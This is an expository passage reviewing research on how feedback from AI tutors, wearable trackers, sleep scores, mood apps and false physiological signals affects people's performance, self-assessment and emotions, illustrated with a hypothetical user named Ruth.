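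The meta-analysis *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students. Students who received AI feedback performed slightly better than those who received human feedback (g = 0.25, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the confidence interval (−0.11 to 0.60) ran from a slight advantage for human feedback to a moderate one for AI. The paper concludes that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two are equal. A separate analysis of language and writing studies gave similar results, with 95% of the variation between studies beyond what chance would explain. Students also had a slightly lower opinion of the AI feedback (g = −0.20), but this difference wasn't significant either.

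Studies that compare AI feedback only with human feedback can't show whether AI feedback is better than none. If a teacher's comments and a chatbot's comments made students worse at a task by the same amount, the two would appear equally effective.

*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) covered seven lessons with written answers for trainee tutors. The 885 participants completed about three lessons each on average. Everyone learned whether their answers were correct, and some could also ask OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for an explanation. Because keen learners were more likely to ask, the researchers adjusted for each person's estimated likelihood of asking. The explanations helped in two of the seven lessons, with effects of 0.28 and 0.33. Learners still overwhelmingly rated them as helpful, the kind of approval that Ammons mistakenly treated as a sign that feedback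 works.

In a live programming course, AI comments were associated with faster work but not clearly with more success. *It's Complicated* (2026) analyzed 15,087 cases in which a student was struggling with an exercise. In the first part of the course, students who received AI comments solved exercises sooner than those who received none. Comments on a single issue were associated with a quicker next attempt, and a longer-range diagnostic format with a slower one. Neither format was clearly associated with whether the student eventually solved the exercise. The comments may save time for students who would have solved the exercise anyway, without improving their skills.

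Too much information may be part of the problem. The Center for Assessment's *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment*, a review of the research, found that ChatGPT often overwhelms students with comments and doesn't indicate which matter most. Students with weaker language skills had particular trouble applying comments that were too complex or too general. Similarly, in the earlier finding about complex tasks, the people who had the most to learn benefited least.

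Many of these studies used models now several generations old. Newer models can probably find more errors and explain them better. But an accurate comment can still discourage someone or direct their attention to the wrong thing, so better models won't necessarily remove the effects Kluger and DeNisi described.

### Whether feedback makes people better judges of their own work

The results above concern how well people perform, but performance can improve without people judging it any more accurately. Judging one's own abilities accurately is a form of self-knowledge, and Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) studied it directly in *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence*.

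Researchers asked 459 upper secondary students to write an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them, and then revise it. GPT-3.5 commented on the first drafts of a randomly chosen group, and the rest revised without comments. The students judged their own writing after the draft and again after the revision, and the researchers compared these judgments with each student's performance.

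On average, the comments made no significant difference to how accurately students judged their own work. But students who had badly misjudged their first draft became more accurate with comments than similar students did without them. Those who had judged their first draft well did not benefit, and their accuracy declined.

The comparison with similar students makes the first result fairly convincing. Without it, the improvement might have been a statistical artifact, since people with an extreme score once tend to score closer to average the next time. The decline among accurate students is less certain because it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and some of these students may have been lucky with their first judgment.

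If the decline is real, it would matter for any assistant that evaluates its users. A student who correctly thinks their essay is fairly good may read a long list of suggestions and conclude that it is poor, or fix every point on the list and then overrate the result. Either way, they would be replacing their own judgment with a less accurate one based on the model's comments. The experiment can't show which of these happened, or whether students would learn over several essays how much weight to give the comments.

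### Criticism from a machine

The old finding that computers gave relatively effective feedback suggests people might take criticism better from an AI than from a person. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 772 participants in China and the United States. In the first two, employees responded to a workplace scenario in which either an AI system or their leader criticized their performance. In the third, participants completed a real task before receiving the criticism.

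Criticism from a leader caused more shame than criticism from an AI, but the AI's criticism did more to lower self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do a task successfully. Both reactions were linked to withdrawal from work, which ranges from daydreaming to lateness and absence.

Li and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They argue that an employee can put a manager's criticism down to a bad mood or to having seen only one bad week, but an AI seems neutral and seems to have all the data. Its criticism is therefore less embarrassing but harder to dismiss. In line with this, the AI's criticism damaged self-efficacy more than the leader's did among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, while the leader's criticism caused more shame among people who thought they knew little about it.

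This complicates the idea that a machine keeps people's attention on the task. Criticism from an AI may spare them the social worry but still make them doubt themselves. However, the experiments compared negative feedback from two sources, so they don't show how either compares with no feedback. Two of the three also relied on people's responses to a described situation, and people who say they would withdraw might not do so in a real job.

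Another experiment tested a way to soften criticism. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a social media job. Several days later, each participant received harsh comments tailored to their letter and revised it. GPT-4 had written the comments, but participants didn't learn this until the end. About half of them, chosen at random, received comments that ended with a short summary presenting the same criticism in an encouraging way.

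The researchers also gave every participant a score of either 4 or 2 out of 5, supposedly relative to the other candidates. They again assigned these sham scores at random, regardless of the letter's quality.

The positive summary made the feedback more pleasant to receive. People who saw it rated how positive the feedback felt at an average of 4.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.92 for the others, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also found the feedback fairer and felt more competent and freer to make their own choices. But they didn't revise their letters significantly more. People who got the low score did, even though it made the feedback feel worse.

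Participants also became less confident about writing cover letters after the harsh comments. The positive summary made them feel better about the criticism but had no detectable effect on this loss of confidence or on how much they changed. A company that judged such a feature by user satisfaction would overestimate its usefulness, as also happens when chatbots flatter users.

The effect of the low score shows that threatening feedback doesn't always make people give up. Being told that one ranks below other applicants should direct attention to the self, which Kluger and DeNisi consider risky. But these participants also had detailed comments on what to fix, and they had already agreed to revise the letter, so working harder was an obvious way to close the gap. Someone who received only the score might have reacted differently. The study also measured how much the text changed, and a heavily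 rewritten letter isn't necessarily better.

### Extending the evidence to feelings and character

These experiments used tasks such as solving problems and writing essays, where a researcher can judge whether someone did better or worse. Kluger and DeNisi deliberately excluded personal feedback unrelated to performance. If Ruth's assistant tells her that she seems anxious on Sunday evenings, she has no task to do well or badly, and it isn't clear whether improvement would mean becoming calmer or becoming more aware of an anxiety she had overlooked.

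Some of the theory may still apply. Ruth might compare the remark with a standard, such as the belief that she ought to enjoy her weekends, and then try to close the gap. "You are a worrier" would probably direct her attention to herself more than "you fell asleep at 12:40." If she hears it just before preparing a difficult presentation, the research on complex tasks gives some reason to expect her work to suffer, but this is an inference that none of these studies tested.

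Ruth also has different options. A student who learns that an answer is wrong can usually look up the right one and try again. Ruth can't correct her anxiety that way, and trying hard to be calm may keep her thinking about it. She can also more easily justify rejecting the feedback, because she has evidence about her feelings that the assistant lacks. A theory of effort and attention doesn't predict when she would accept the feedback as true, or whether accepting it would change what she feels.

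## How step counts, sleep scores and mood logs change behavior and experience

Suppose Ruth wakes up on a Monday and her watch shows a sleep score of 61 out of 100. She may learn from the score that she slept worse than she realized. She may set a target, such as reaching 80 by the end of the week. She may also expect to be tired in her nine o'clock meeting, and then notice every yawn.

A single number can provide information, set a target and shape expectations at the same time, so these effects are hard to separate. Most trials of trackers test information and targets together, because the devices come with goals and often with counseling. Researchers use sham feedback to study expectations separately.

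### Whether trackers make people more active

People know only roughly how active they are, so a tracker can give many of them new information. *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* (Zahrt, Evans and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which perceived and actual activity had a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

People in tracker programs walk more. Ferguson, Olds and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health*, combined 39 earlier reviews covering more than 160,000 people. *Wearables found to be effective at improving user health*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that they found gains of about 1,800 steps and 40 minutes of walking a day, and a weight loss of about 2.2 pounds. The step and walking figures don't fit together well, since most people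 can walk 1,800 steps in about 20 minutes, so they may come from different reviews.

The gains also seem to shrink over time. *Wearable Activity Tracker–Based Interventions for Physical Activity, Body Composition, and Physical Function* pooled trials with older adults. When the programs ended, participants' daily step counts were 0.58 standard deviations higher than those of people receiving usual care. At a short-term follow-up the difference was 0.23, though only four of the 15 trials included one. Another meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications*, covered older adults with health conditions and found a short-term gain of 1,671 steps a day. Only three trials, with 263 people in total, followed participants for longer, and the confidence interval for their average effect ran from a loss of 963 steps a day to a gain of 3,058.

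*Efficacy of activity tracker-based interventions and their behavioral components* reviewed ten trials that measured steps, and seven found an increase. It is unclear how much of the increase came from seeing the step count and how much from having a goal. The successful programs usually combined the tracker with goals and feedback, but so did some of the unsuccessful ones.

Zahrt and colleagues' experiment suggests that information alone may do little. They gave adults an Apple Watch with the step count hidden for a week and then visible for four. The 41 people who saw accurate counts averaged 6,751 steps a day before and 6,981 after, a difference that chance could easily explain. They did come to see their activity as healthier than they had thought. The researchers had told everyone that each additional step was valuable, which is a vaguer aim than 10,000 steps a day. No group went without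 a step count for all five weeks, so other changes over that time may have affected the results.

### When a wearable made a weight-loss program less effective

The best-known disappointing result comes from the IDEA trial, which Jakicic and colleagues (2016) reported in *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention on Long-term Weight Loss*. They recruited 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35. Everyone started with six months of a low-calorie diet, more exercise and group counseling. Half then recorded their diet and exercise on a website, while the other half got a wearable activity tracker with its own website.

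After two years, people with the wearable had lost an average of 3.5 kg, compared with 5.9 kg for people without it. The confidence interval for the difference was 1.0 to 3.7 kg, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The trial doesn't show why this happened. Some people may have treated a good activity reading as permission to eat more, but the groups didn't differ significantly in diet or physical activity. It may also take more thought to type in one's own exercise than to read it off a device. Because the comparison group was also monitoring itself, the trial shows that this wearable worked less well than self-recording, but it doesn't show that the wearable was worse than no monitoring.

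Weight and step counts don't measure whether people still enjoy what they are doing. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), by the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin, reports six experiments on everyday activities such as coloring, walking and reading. When people's activity was measured, they did more of it but enjoyed it less.

Etkin argues that measurement makes a pleasant activity feel like work by drawing attention to output. Psychologists had long known that paying people for something they enjoy can have this effect, but Etkin's participants received no reward for higher numbers. Measurement also made people less inclined to continue. This could help explain why the gains from trackers fade, although tracker trials rarely measure whether participants still enjoy walking. This effect should matter less for people who never enjoyed the activity, such as someone who walks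 only because a doctor told them to.

### Nguyen's argument about clear numbers

C. Thi Nguyen's *The Seduction of Clarity* (2021) warns that clear numbers can discourage further questions. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a signal that they can stop thinking about a subject. Nguyen argues that a feeling of clarity serves as that signal, but that people can have the feeling without understanding the subject. A score is easy to remember and compare, so it can feel clear even to someone who has no idea how the device calculated it.

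If Ruth wakes up feeling awful and isn't wearing a watch that tracks her sleep, she may wonder whether the cause was the wine, the late phone call or something at work. If her watch shows a sleep score of 61, she may decide that she slept badly and stop looking for a cause, even though the score only rates her sleep and doesn't explain why it was bad.

Nguyen also argues that a simple measure can replace the value it was supposed to stand for, which he calls value capture. Ruth may begin by wanting to feel rested, but that is hard to define, so she adopts the sleep score because it is easy to follow. Six months later, she goes to bed early to protect it even when she would have been happier staying up with friends. Osler gives the example of language learners who start out wanting to know French and end up wanting praise from Duolingo's cartoon bird. Osler also worries that people will pay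 less attention to qualities no device can count, such as kindness and patience.

But people don't always use trackers so obediently. The anthropologists Dawn Nafus and Jamie Sherman (2014) studied the Quantified Self movement, whose members track themselves and discuss the results. They found that members often changed what they tracked and questioned the categories that companies had built into their devices. Nafus and Sherman called this "soft resistance". People can also use tracking data to investigate a problem. Osler describes women who recorded their symptoms in an app and used the records to help doctors diagnose endometriosis, a painful condition that doctors often miss.

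These cases show that people can keep asking questions about themselves after they have numbers, but people who attend meetings about their own data are unusually curious about it. Someone who got a watch for their birthday may be more likely to take the score at face value. Etkin's experiments support part of Nguyen's argument by showing that counting can change how an activity feels, but they didn't test whether people with a score ask fewer questions about themselves.

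### Telling people they slept badly

Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that supposedly measured their sleep. The next morning, at each person's usual rising time, the watch displayed sham feedback, with 31 people reading that they had slept efficiently and 32 that they hadn't. Participants rated their mood, alertness and fatigue just before seeing the feedback, at noon and at 3 p.m., then came to the laboratory in the evening.

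By evening, people whose false score was bad felt less alert (d = 0.79) and more sleepy or tired (d = 0.55) than people whose false score was good. But the two groups did not detectably differ (d = 0.12) on a vigilance test, which measures how reliably people respond to a signal.

With 63 people, the vigilance result has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation in either direction, so the bad news could have moderately impaired performance. The experiment also had no group without feedback. Mood and alertness improved more between getting up and noon in people who got good news, so part of the difference between the groups may come from a pleasant surprise rather than from harm caused by the bad news.

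Semler and Harvey (2005) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment in *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*. According to Massive Science, telling people with insomnia that they had slept poorly impaired their daytime functioning, regardless of how they had actually slept.

Sleep scores may have less influence on people without insomnia. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (2022), Robson, Ellis and Elder asked 54 self-described good sleepers to keep a sleep diary for two weeks. Halfway through, they emailed each person a sleep score that they said an algorithm had calculated from the diary. The score was either 92 out of 100, in green with a smiling face, or 22 out of 100, in red with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people with complete data, the bad score had no detectable effect on anxiety, racing thoughts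 at bedtime or reported sleep length.

This doesn't contradict the insomnia experiment, because Robson and colleagues studied sleep over the following week, not tiredness the next day. They also couldn't tell how long anyone had looked at the email, and someone who has just recorded seven decent nights might not believe a score of 22. The participants may not have been very good sleepers, since they averaged 9.28 on a standard questionnaire where a score above 5 usually indicates poor sleep.

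These experiments gave people a single false score, whereas wearables show a new score every day. A trial registered in 2024 was designed to overstate or understate people's Fitbit sleep hours by 10% for two weeks. Syfrah (2024), a website that republishes registry entries, lists the trial as terminated and shows no results.

### Placebo sleep

A false sleep reading may change how well people think. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) told students that adults normally spend 20 to 25% of their sleep in REM, the stage with the most vivid dreams. They added that people who get less do worse on tests of learning and memory, while people who get more do better. They then attached electrodes to each student, supposedly to work out the previous night's REM sleep from traces left in the body, though no such technique exists. Finally, they showed each student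 a fake spreadsheet with a REM figure of either 16.2% or 28.7%, chosen at random.

The students then took a demanding test in which they heard a digit every 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the digit before it. In the first experiment, with 50 students, those led to think they had slept badly averaged 22.1 correct answers out of 50, and those led to think they had slept well averaged 34.8. This difference is about two standard deviations, which is implausibly large to come from hearing one sentence about REM sleep. Students' own ratings of how well they had slept didn't predict their scores.

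The experimenter who gave this test knew which result each student had received and could have unintentionally influenced them. In a second experiment, someone who didn't know which results the students had received gave the tests, and the difference on the addition test fell to about 0.8 standard deviations. This experiment also included three other tests, and the table shows the average scores of the 56 students who received false results.

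| Test | Told they slept badly | Told they slept well | Published adult average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits at speed | 26.2 | 32.2 | 36.0 |
| Listing words that start with a given letter | 43.9 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| Matching symbols to numbers | 59.8 | 64.2 | 61.9 |
| Repeating a string of digits | 7.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The researchers had expected no effect on repeating digits, because real sleep loss rarely affects it, but they had expected an effect on matching symbols.

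Draganich and Erdal concluded that bad news about sleep impaired addition and good news improved word-finding, but they compared the students with published averages for other people. A comparison with the average scores of 58 other students they tested, who received no false result, would have been much more informative. They used this group only to check whether people who reported better sleep scored higher. They found no significant relationship and took this as evidence that students weren't simply acting as they thought the researchers wanted. But the 58 students had never heard that low REM sleep leads to bad scores, so they had no prediction to act out.

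Among students told they had slept badly, those who felt they had slept well did better on the word-finding task (a correlation of 0.52), but students' own impressions made no difference among those told they had slept well. Perhaps some people put more weight on their own judgment when a device gives them unwelcome news. Only 27 students were told they had slept badly, so a larger study would need to test this.

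The second experiment replicated the first, but the same researchers ran both. No independent team seems to have published a replication of the exact procedure. The closest study is *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020), an exploratory experiment in which 16 people spent one night with eight hours available for sleep and another with five. Some clocks ran fast or slow, so people could be wrong about how long they had been given. After five hours, people reacted faster if they thought it had been eight, and after eight hours they reacted more slowly if they thought it had been five.

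Other evidence conflicts with this. *The relationship between subjective sleep quality and cognitive performance* pooled three studies of healthy young adults and found that people who thought they slept badly did no worse on tests of memory and other mental skills. This suggests that believing one has slept badly is not enough to impair thinking, although an official-looking reading may have more influence than a vague impression. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes an experiment in which people expected a tone to help or hinder their thinking. Their expectations strongly affected how well they thought they had done, but not how well they actually did. The paper also lists several experiments in which expectations did change test scores.

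There is better evidence that a false sleep score changes how tired people feel than that it changes how well they think. A change in feeling alone is still a problem for self-knowledge, because if a wrong score makes someone feel tired, the tiredness is real but will seem to confirm the score.

### False step counts

In a longer experiment, Zahrt and colleagues used an app that showed 40 people step counts 40% below their real ones, and another 40 people counts 40% above, for four weeks. On a day with 7,000 real steps, someone in the first group would see 4,200 and someone in the second 9,800.

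People who saw reduced step counts came to see their activity as less adequate, while those who saw accurate counts came to see theirs as more adequate. People with reduced counts also came to have worse mental health, self-esteem, diet, blood pressure and resting heart rate than people with accurate counts. They still walked about as much as before, averaging 7,025 steps in the first week and 7,046 after that. Zahrt and colleagues concluded that beliefs about one's activity can affect health independently of the activity itself.

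On a five-point scale, mental health improved by 0.15 points in the group shown accurate step counts. It fell by 0.04 points in the group shown reduced counts, which is indistinguishable from no change. People who saw the reduced counts may have missed a benefit without feeling clearly worse.

The physical results are harder to attribute to beliefs. Average blood pressure fell in the group given only accurate counts and rose slightly in the other three, including one that saw accurate counts and learned to think more positively about its activity. Resting heart rate rose by 3.9 beats a minute in people with reduced counts, but also by 3.6 in people with raised counts, who had no reason to feel inadequate. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they ran, and the results for blood pressure and heart rate only just reached significance (p = 0.048 and 0.049). They describe all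 their results as preliminary.

People shown inflated step counts did not think better of their activity than people shown accurate ones. Flattering numbers may influence people less than discouraging ones, or the accurate totals may already have been a pleasant surprise. The final sample of 162 excluded 45 people, some because they had guessed that their counts were false. Such exclusions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

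The group that learned to think more positively watched short videos about how beliefs can affect health, then practiced noticing everyday exertion, such as housework, and counting it as exercise. Their opinion of their activity improved by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as for people who saw only accurate counts, and they reported fewer difficulties in everyday life than those people did. Their step counts didn't change. They may have learned something true, since housework is exercise. But the scale measured how favorable their beliefs were, not how accurate, so the lesson may have improved their self-concept without improving their self-knowledge.

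### Anxiety about sleep scores

In 2017 Baron and colleagues described three patients in *Orthosomnia: Are Some Patients Taking the Quantified Self Too Far?* They coined "orthosomnia" for "a perfectionistic quest for the ideal sleep", as quoted by Robson and colleagues. One man felt pressure every night to make his tracker show at least eight hours of sleep. An overnight laboratory test found that one woman had slept deeply, but she still wanted to know why her Fitbit showed poor sleep. She clearly deferred to a consumer device despite much better evidence.

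Three patients can't show how common this is or whether the trackers caused it. People who already worry about their sleep are more likely to buy a tracker and to visit a sleep clinic. But the cases suggest how a score could sustain insomnia. Worrying about the score makes it harder to fall asleep, which lowers the next score.

Tracker data can also relieve insomnia when people get help interpreting it. People with insomnia often believe they slept much less than a sensor records. Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023), in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, gave 113 people with insomnia symptoms a Fitbit and gave most of them a headband that recorded brain activity. Half the participants could see their data for five weeks. They had a session on why sensor readings might differ from a person's own sense of their sleep, and received weekly reports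 comparing the two. The other half wore the devices without seeing the data and learned about healthy sleep habits.

People who saw their data with guidance ended up with milder insomnia (d = 0.51), but their estimates of how long they had slept were not measurably closer to the sensors' than the other group's were. The sensors were also an imperfect standard, since Fitbits tend to overestimate how long people with insomnia sleep. The trial can't separate the effect of the data from that of the guidance.

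Spina and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Downey and Bonnet woke people with insomnia up to 27 times a night to tell them what the sleep recording showed. This may have improved the participants' judgment, since their estimates of their sleep afterward agreed better with the recordings. They could repeatedly compare a fresh impression with the recording, which a single morning score doesn't allow.

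### Mood logs

Mood apps differ from step counters because the user supplies the data. If Ruth enters "anxious, 7 out of 10" every evening, the app can show her a pattern over time, but it can't check her entries. Entering the rating may also affect her, though research on repeated questions suggests the effect is usually small.

In *Self-monitoring Using Mobile Phones in the Early Stages of Adolescent Depression* (2012), Kauer and colleagues studied 114 young Australians who had gone to a doctor with mental health problems. One group used a phone program to record mood, stress and coping, while a comparison group answered questions about other parts of daily life. The doctors received a summary of the records. The young people who tracked their mood reported a greater increase in emotional self-awareness than the comparison group, but their depression did not improve significantly more.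 The trial measured self-awareness with a questionnaire, so it shows that they felt they understood their emotions better but doesn't establish whether they actually did.

Feedback on mood records may matter more than keeping them. In a trial of 102 outpatients with depression, Kramer and colleagues (2014) gave some patients a device that asked about their mood and activities several times a day for six weeks. Some of these patients also met weekly with a researcher, who showed them which activities went along with positive feelings. This group improved more than patients who received usual treatment. But Bastiaansen and colleagues (2020) found no such benefit in ZELF-i, a Dutch trial with 161 patients. Depression improved no more in patients who answered questions five times a day for four weeks and received personal feedback on their activities or their thinking than in patients who received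 treatment alone.

Mood tracking may even make some people worse. The MONARCA I trial, by Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues (2015), gave smartphones to 78 patients with bipolar disorder. Half of them rated their mood and other symptoms daily for six months, and a nurse contacted them if the ratings suggested a relapse. The other half used their phones normally. Tracking didn't significantly reduce depressive or manic symptoms. Patients who tracked their mood tended to have more lasting depressive symptoms, but the difference was statistically significant only in some subgroups. Perhaps rating their mood every day kept reminding depressed patients how bad they felt, or regular contact with a nurse made them more willing to report it.

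A later trial by the same group, MONARCA II, again found no effect on symptom severity, but patients who used the app reported a better quality of life and less stress. Mood tracking therefore has no consistent effect on symptoms. None of these trials could show whether patients judged their moods more accurately, because their own reports were the only direct evidence of how they felt.

### AI coaches

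An AI coach turns tracker data into advice. When Ruth's score is 61, the coach can explain which measurements lowered it, propose an earlier bedtime as a target and warn her to expect low energy. The experiments with sham feedback suggest that this warning could make her feel more tired even if the score is wrong, though none of them tested a chatbot.

Much of the research evaluates the quality of AI advice. In *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (2025), Khasentino and colleagues at Google trained a model on wearable data and had experts grade its answers to 857 case studies. Its fitness advice was about as good as that of human experts, but its sleep advice was slightly worse. The graders judged only the text of the advice, so the case studies couldn't show how it would affect the person who received it.

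In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 adults at risk of diabetes to either a program led by human coaches or an app that used AI to personalize its messages. The app was about as effective as the coaches, with 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group meeting a combined goal for weight, activity and blood sugar after a year. The trial didn't examine what participants had learned about themselves.

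Of these studies, *Bloom* (2025) came closest to addressing self-knowledge. Jörke and colleagues had 54 people use an exercise app for four weeks, either with or without a chatbot coach. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them. People with the chatbot believed more strongly that activity was good for them, enjoyed it more and were kinder to themselves about it. As with Zahrt and colleagues' videos, the coaching changed people's beliefs more than their behavior. The study didn't test whether people also became better at judging how active they were.

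## What happens when a system tells people what they feel

A sleep laboratory can check whether Ruth's watch was right about her sleep, but her assistant's remark that she seems anxious on Sunday evenings is much harder to check. The main evidence about a feeling is the person's own report, and the remark may change that report. If Ruth has only a vague sense of unease, hearing the word "anxious" could lead her to interpret it as anxiety.

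### Why feelings are open to suggestion

Suppose Ruth notices on a Sunday evening that her heart is beating fast. She might be nervous about Monday, looking forward to her sister's call, or feeling the effects of coffee she drank after dinner. A fast heartbeat feels much the same in each case, so she has to work out what it means partly from the situation.

*Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* (Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential theory that emotional experience comes from combining bodily arousal with clues about its cause. The researchers cite experiments in which people found erotic material more arousing after exercise, perhaps because they attributed some of their raised pulse to the material. In another experiment, people given a drug that raised their heart rate interpreted the arousal as anger or elation,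 depending on the social situation. Later attempts to repeat the drug experiment had mixed results.

Theories of emotion differ on how much a label can affect what someone feels. According to appraisal theories, an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event, for example as a threat or as a challenge they can meet. If the assistant's remark leads Ruth to look for a threat and she settles on Monday's meeting, she may become more anxious. Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives labels a larger role. Barrett argues that the brain makes emotions by sorting sensations into categories that people learn from their language and culture. The word "anxious" could then help turn Ruth's unease into anxiety rather than tiredness or boredom.

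The psychologist Paul Ekman held the opposing view, that everyone has the same few basic emotions, each with its own typical facial expression. According to *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022), emotion-recognition software relies on this theory more than any other, usually with a list of six emotions: disgust, fear, joy, sadness, anger and surprise. If Ekman is right, Ruth is either afraid or not, whatever anyone calls it. A wrong label would give her a false belief about her emotion without changing the emotion, though the belief might then upset her.

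This disagreement affects how to read the experiments below. If people say they are stressed after a device has labeled them stressed, their ratings alone can't show whether the device misled them about their feelings or helped create the stress.

### False heartbeats

In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed 60 male students pictures of seminude women while playing taped sounds that he falsely said were their own heartbeats. The beats sped up or slowed down with some pictures and stayed steady with others. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies of this kind, reports that students rated the pictures highest when their hearts seemed to speed up and lowest when the beats stayed steady. Other students, who heard the same sounds but thought they were just noise, gave lower ratings.

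The review covers five later studies with erotic pictures, all of which found higher ratings with a speeding heartbeat than with a steady one. The effect of a slowing heartbeat was less clear, and none of the studies found a statistically significant difference between slowing and steady heartbeats.

False feedback of a speeding heartbeat has also made pictures of accident victims and skin diseases seem more unpleasant. In *False autonomic feedback*, Parkinson and Colgan played men a rising tone that supposedly tracked their skin's response to pictures of animals, and the tone generally made nice animals seem nicer and nasty ones nastier. In *Power Modulates Over-Reliance on False Cardiac Arousal When Judging Target Attractiveness*, women reacted to pictures of male models much as Valins's students had reacted to pictures of women, especially if the researchers had made them feel powerful.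 But the effect doesn't always appear. In *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior*, researchers tried to reduce people's fear of snakes by playing them heartbeats that suggested they weren't afraid, and it made no difference to any measure of fear.

Valins concluded that believing one's heart has reacted is enough to change how one feels about something. Stern and colleagues disagreed in *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972). They measured students' real bodily responses and argued that the sounds made people pay more attention, which caused real arousal. According to Sun and colleagues' account of the study, when students thought the sounds had nothing to do with their hearts, a speeding beat had an effect only if the researchers told them to attend to the sounds. This supports the role of attention, because the students who were told to attend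 had no false belief about their hearts that could explain their ratings.

The students may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. *False physiological feedback and emotion* (Beck, Elliott and colleagues, 1988) tested 17 combinations of instructions, pictures and feedback, including tourist slides and feedback about blinking. In the last of its four experiments, only people who said they were supposed to rate the feedback slides higher did so. This is a serious problem for the whole line of research, because a rating that someone gives to please a researcher is not evidence of what they feel. An assistant could have a similar problem. If it suggests that Ruth is anxious and she replies "I suppose so", she may only be going along with it, but the assistant will record her answer as confirmation.

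Suggestion seems to work best when people are unsure how to react. In *Active search, mediation, and the manipulation of cue dimensions*, false feedback stopped affecting ratings when the pictures were less ambiguous. Similarly, in *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, false heartbeat feedback made neutral faces seem more emotional. These results fit Bem's theory that people rely on outside clues about themselves mainly when their inner ones are weak.

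### EmotionCheck and other calming signals

If a false signal can intensify feelings, it might also reduce them. In 2016 Costa and colleagues tested EmotionCheck, a wristband that vibrates like a heartbeat, on 67 students who had to give a presentation. One group felt vibrations at their real heart rate. Another felt a slow 60 beats a minute, which they believed was their own heart rate. A third felt the same slow vibration with no explanation, and a fourth felt no vibration.

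Students with the false slow heartbeat were less anxious than those with no vibration (p = 0.014) and those who felt their real heartbeat (p = 0.018). But Sun and colleagues report no significant difference between the false heartbeat and the unexplained vibration. The students may have calmed down because they thought their hearts were calm, or because a slow rhythm on the wrist is soothing in itself. A later study by Azevedo and colleagues has the same ambiguity. People preparing a speech were less anxious, and their skin showed less arousal, when they felt a pulse 20% slower than their resting heart rate, but the comparison group felt no pulse.

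If the EmotionCheck wristband worked because people believed its feedback, it calmed them by misinforming them about their bodies. A student who wrongly concludes from it that presentations don't make their heart race becomes calmer but understands their own reactions less accurately.

Accurate feedback can also reduce fear. Telch and colleagues asked 54 students with a fear of enclosed spaces to spend 30 minutes in a small chamber. Those who heard tones that followed their real heart rate were less afraid afterward than those who heard steady tones or none. Hearing their hearts slow as they stayed inside may have helped them, whereas a student about to give a presentation would only have felt their heart race.

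Sun and colleagues rated only four of the 25 studies as good quality, 19 as fair and two as poor. Most took place at universities, with 30 to 60 participants, and the experimenters chose emotions that were easy to produce in a laboratory. The studies offer little evidence about the effects of months of such feedback.

### "Alert and engaged" or "stressed"

People given false heartbeat feedback still have to decide what they are feeling, but many newer devices tell them. Hollis and colleagues studied this kind of feedback in *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018). They first surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in technology that automatically tracks stress and emotions. Many respondents expected it to measure their emotions objectively.

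The researchers then tested 64 people with a system that displayed skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. It presented the data as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation.

People's judgments of their own emotions shifted significantly with the system's wording. They described strategies for testing whether the system was right, but deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

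That belief was wrong in an important way. Skin conductance indicates how aroused someone is, but people sweat when they are excited as well as when they are afraid, so the data couldn't show whether the arousal was pleasant and fitted both labels equally well. The participants' own sense of whether they felt good or bad was better evidence on that question than the sensor data, but some of them disregarded it.

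Beck and colleagues' objection also applies here, because people may have given the answers they thought were expected. Some participants explained why they had trusted the system over themselves, which makes this less likely, but such explanations can be wrong, as they were for the shoppers who chose stockings by position. It is also unclear whether the label changed what people felt or only what they called it.

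Hollis and colleagues suggest that designers could use such framing to help people. They cite research in which students did better on a graduate admissions test after learning to think of their arousal differently. "Alert and engaged" may therefore be a more useful label than "stressed" before an exam. But a company that always chose the more helpful label would be trying to manage its users' feelings, and users might mistake its advice for a measurement.

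### Heartbeat feedback since 2018

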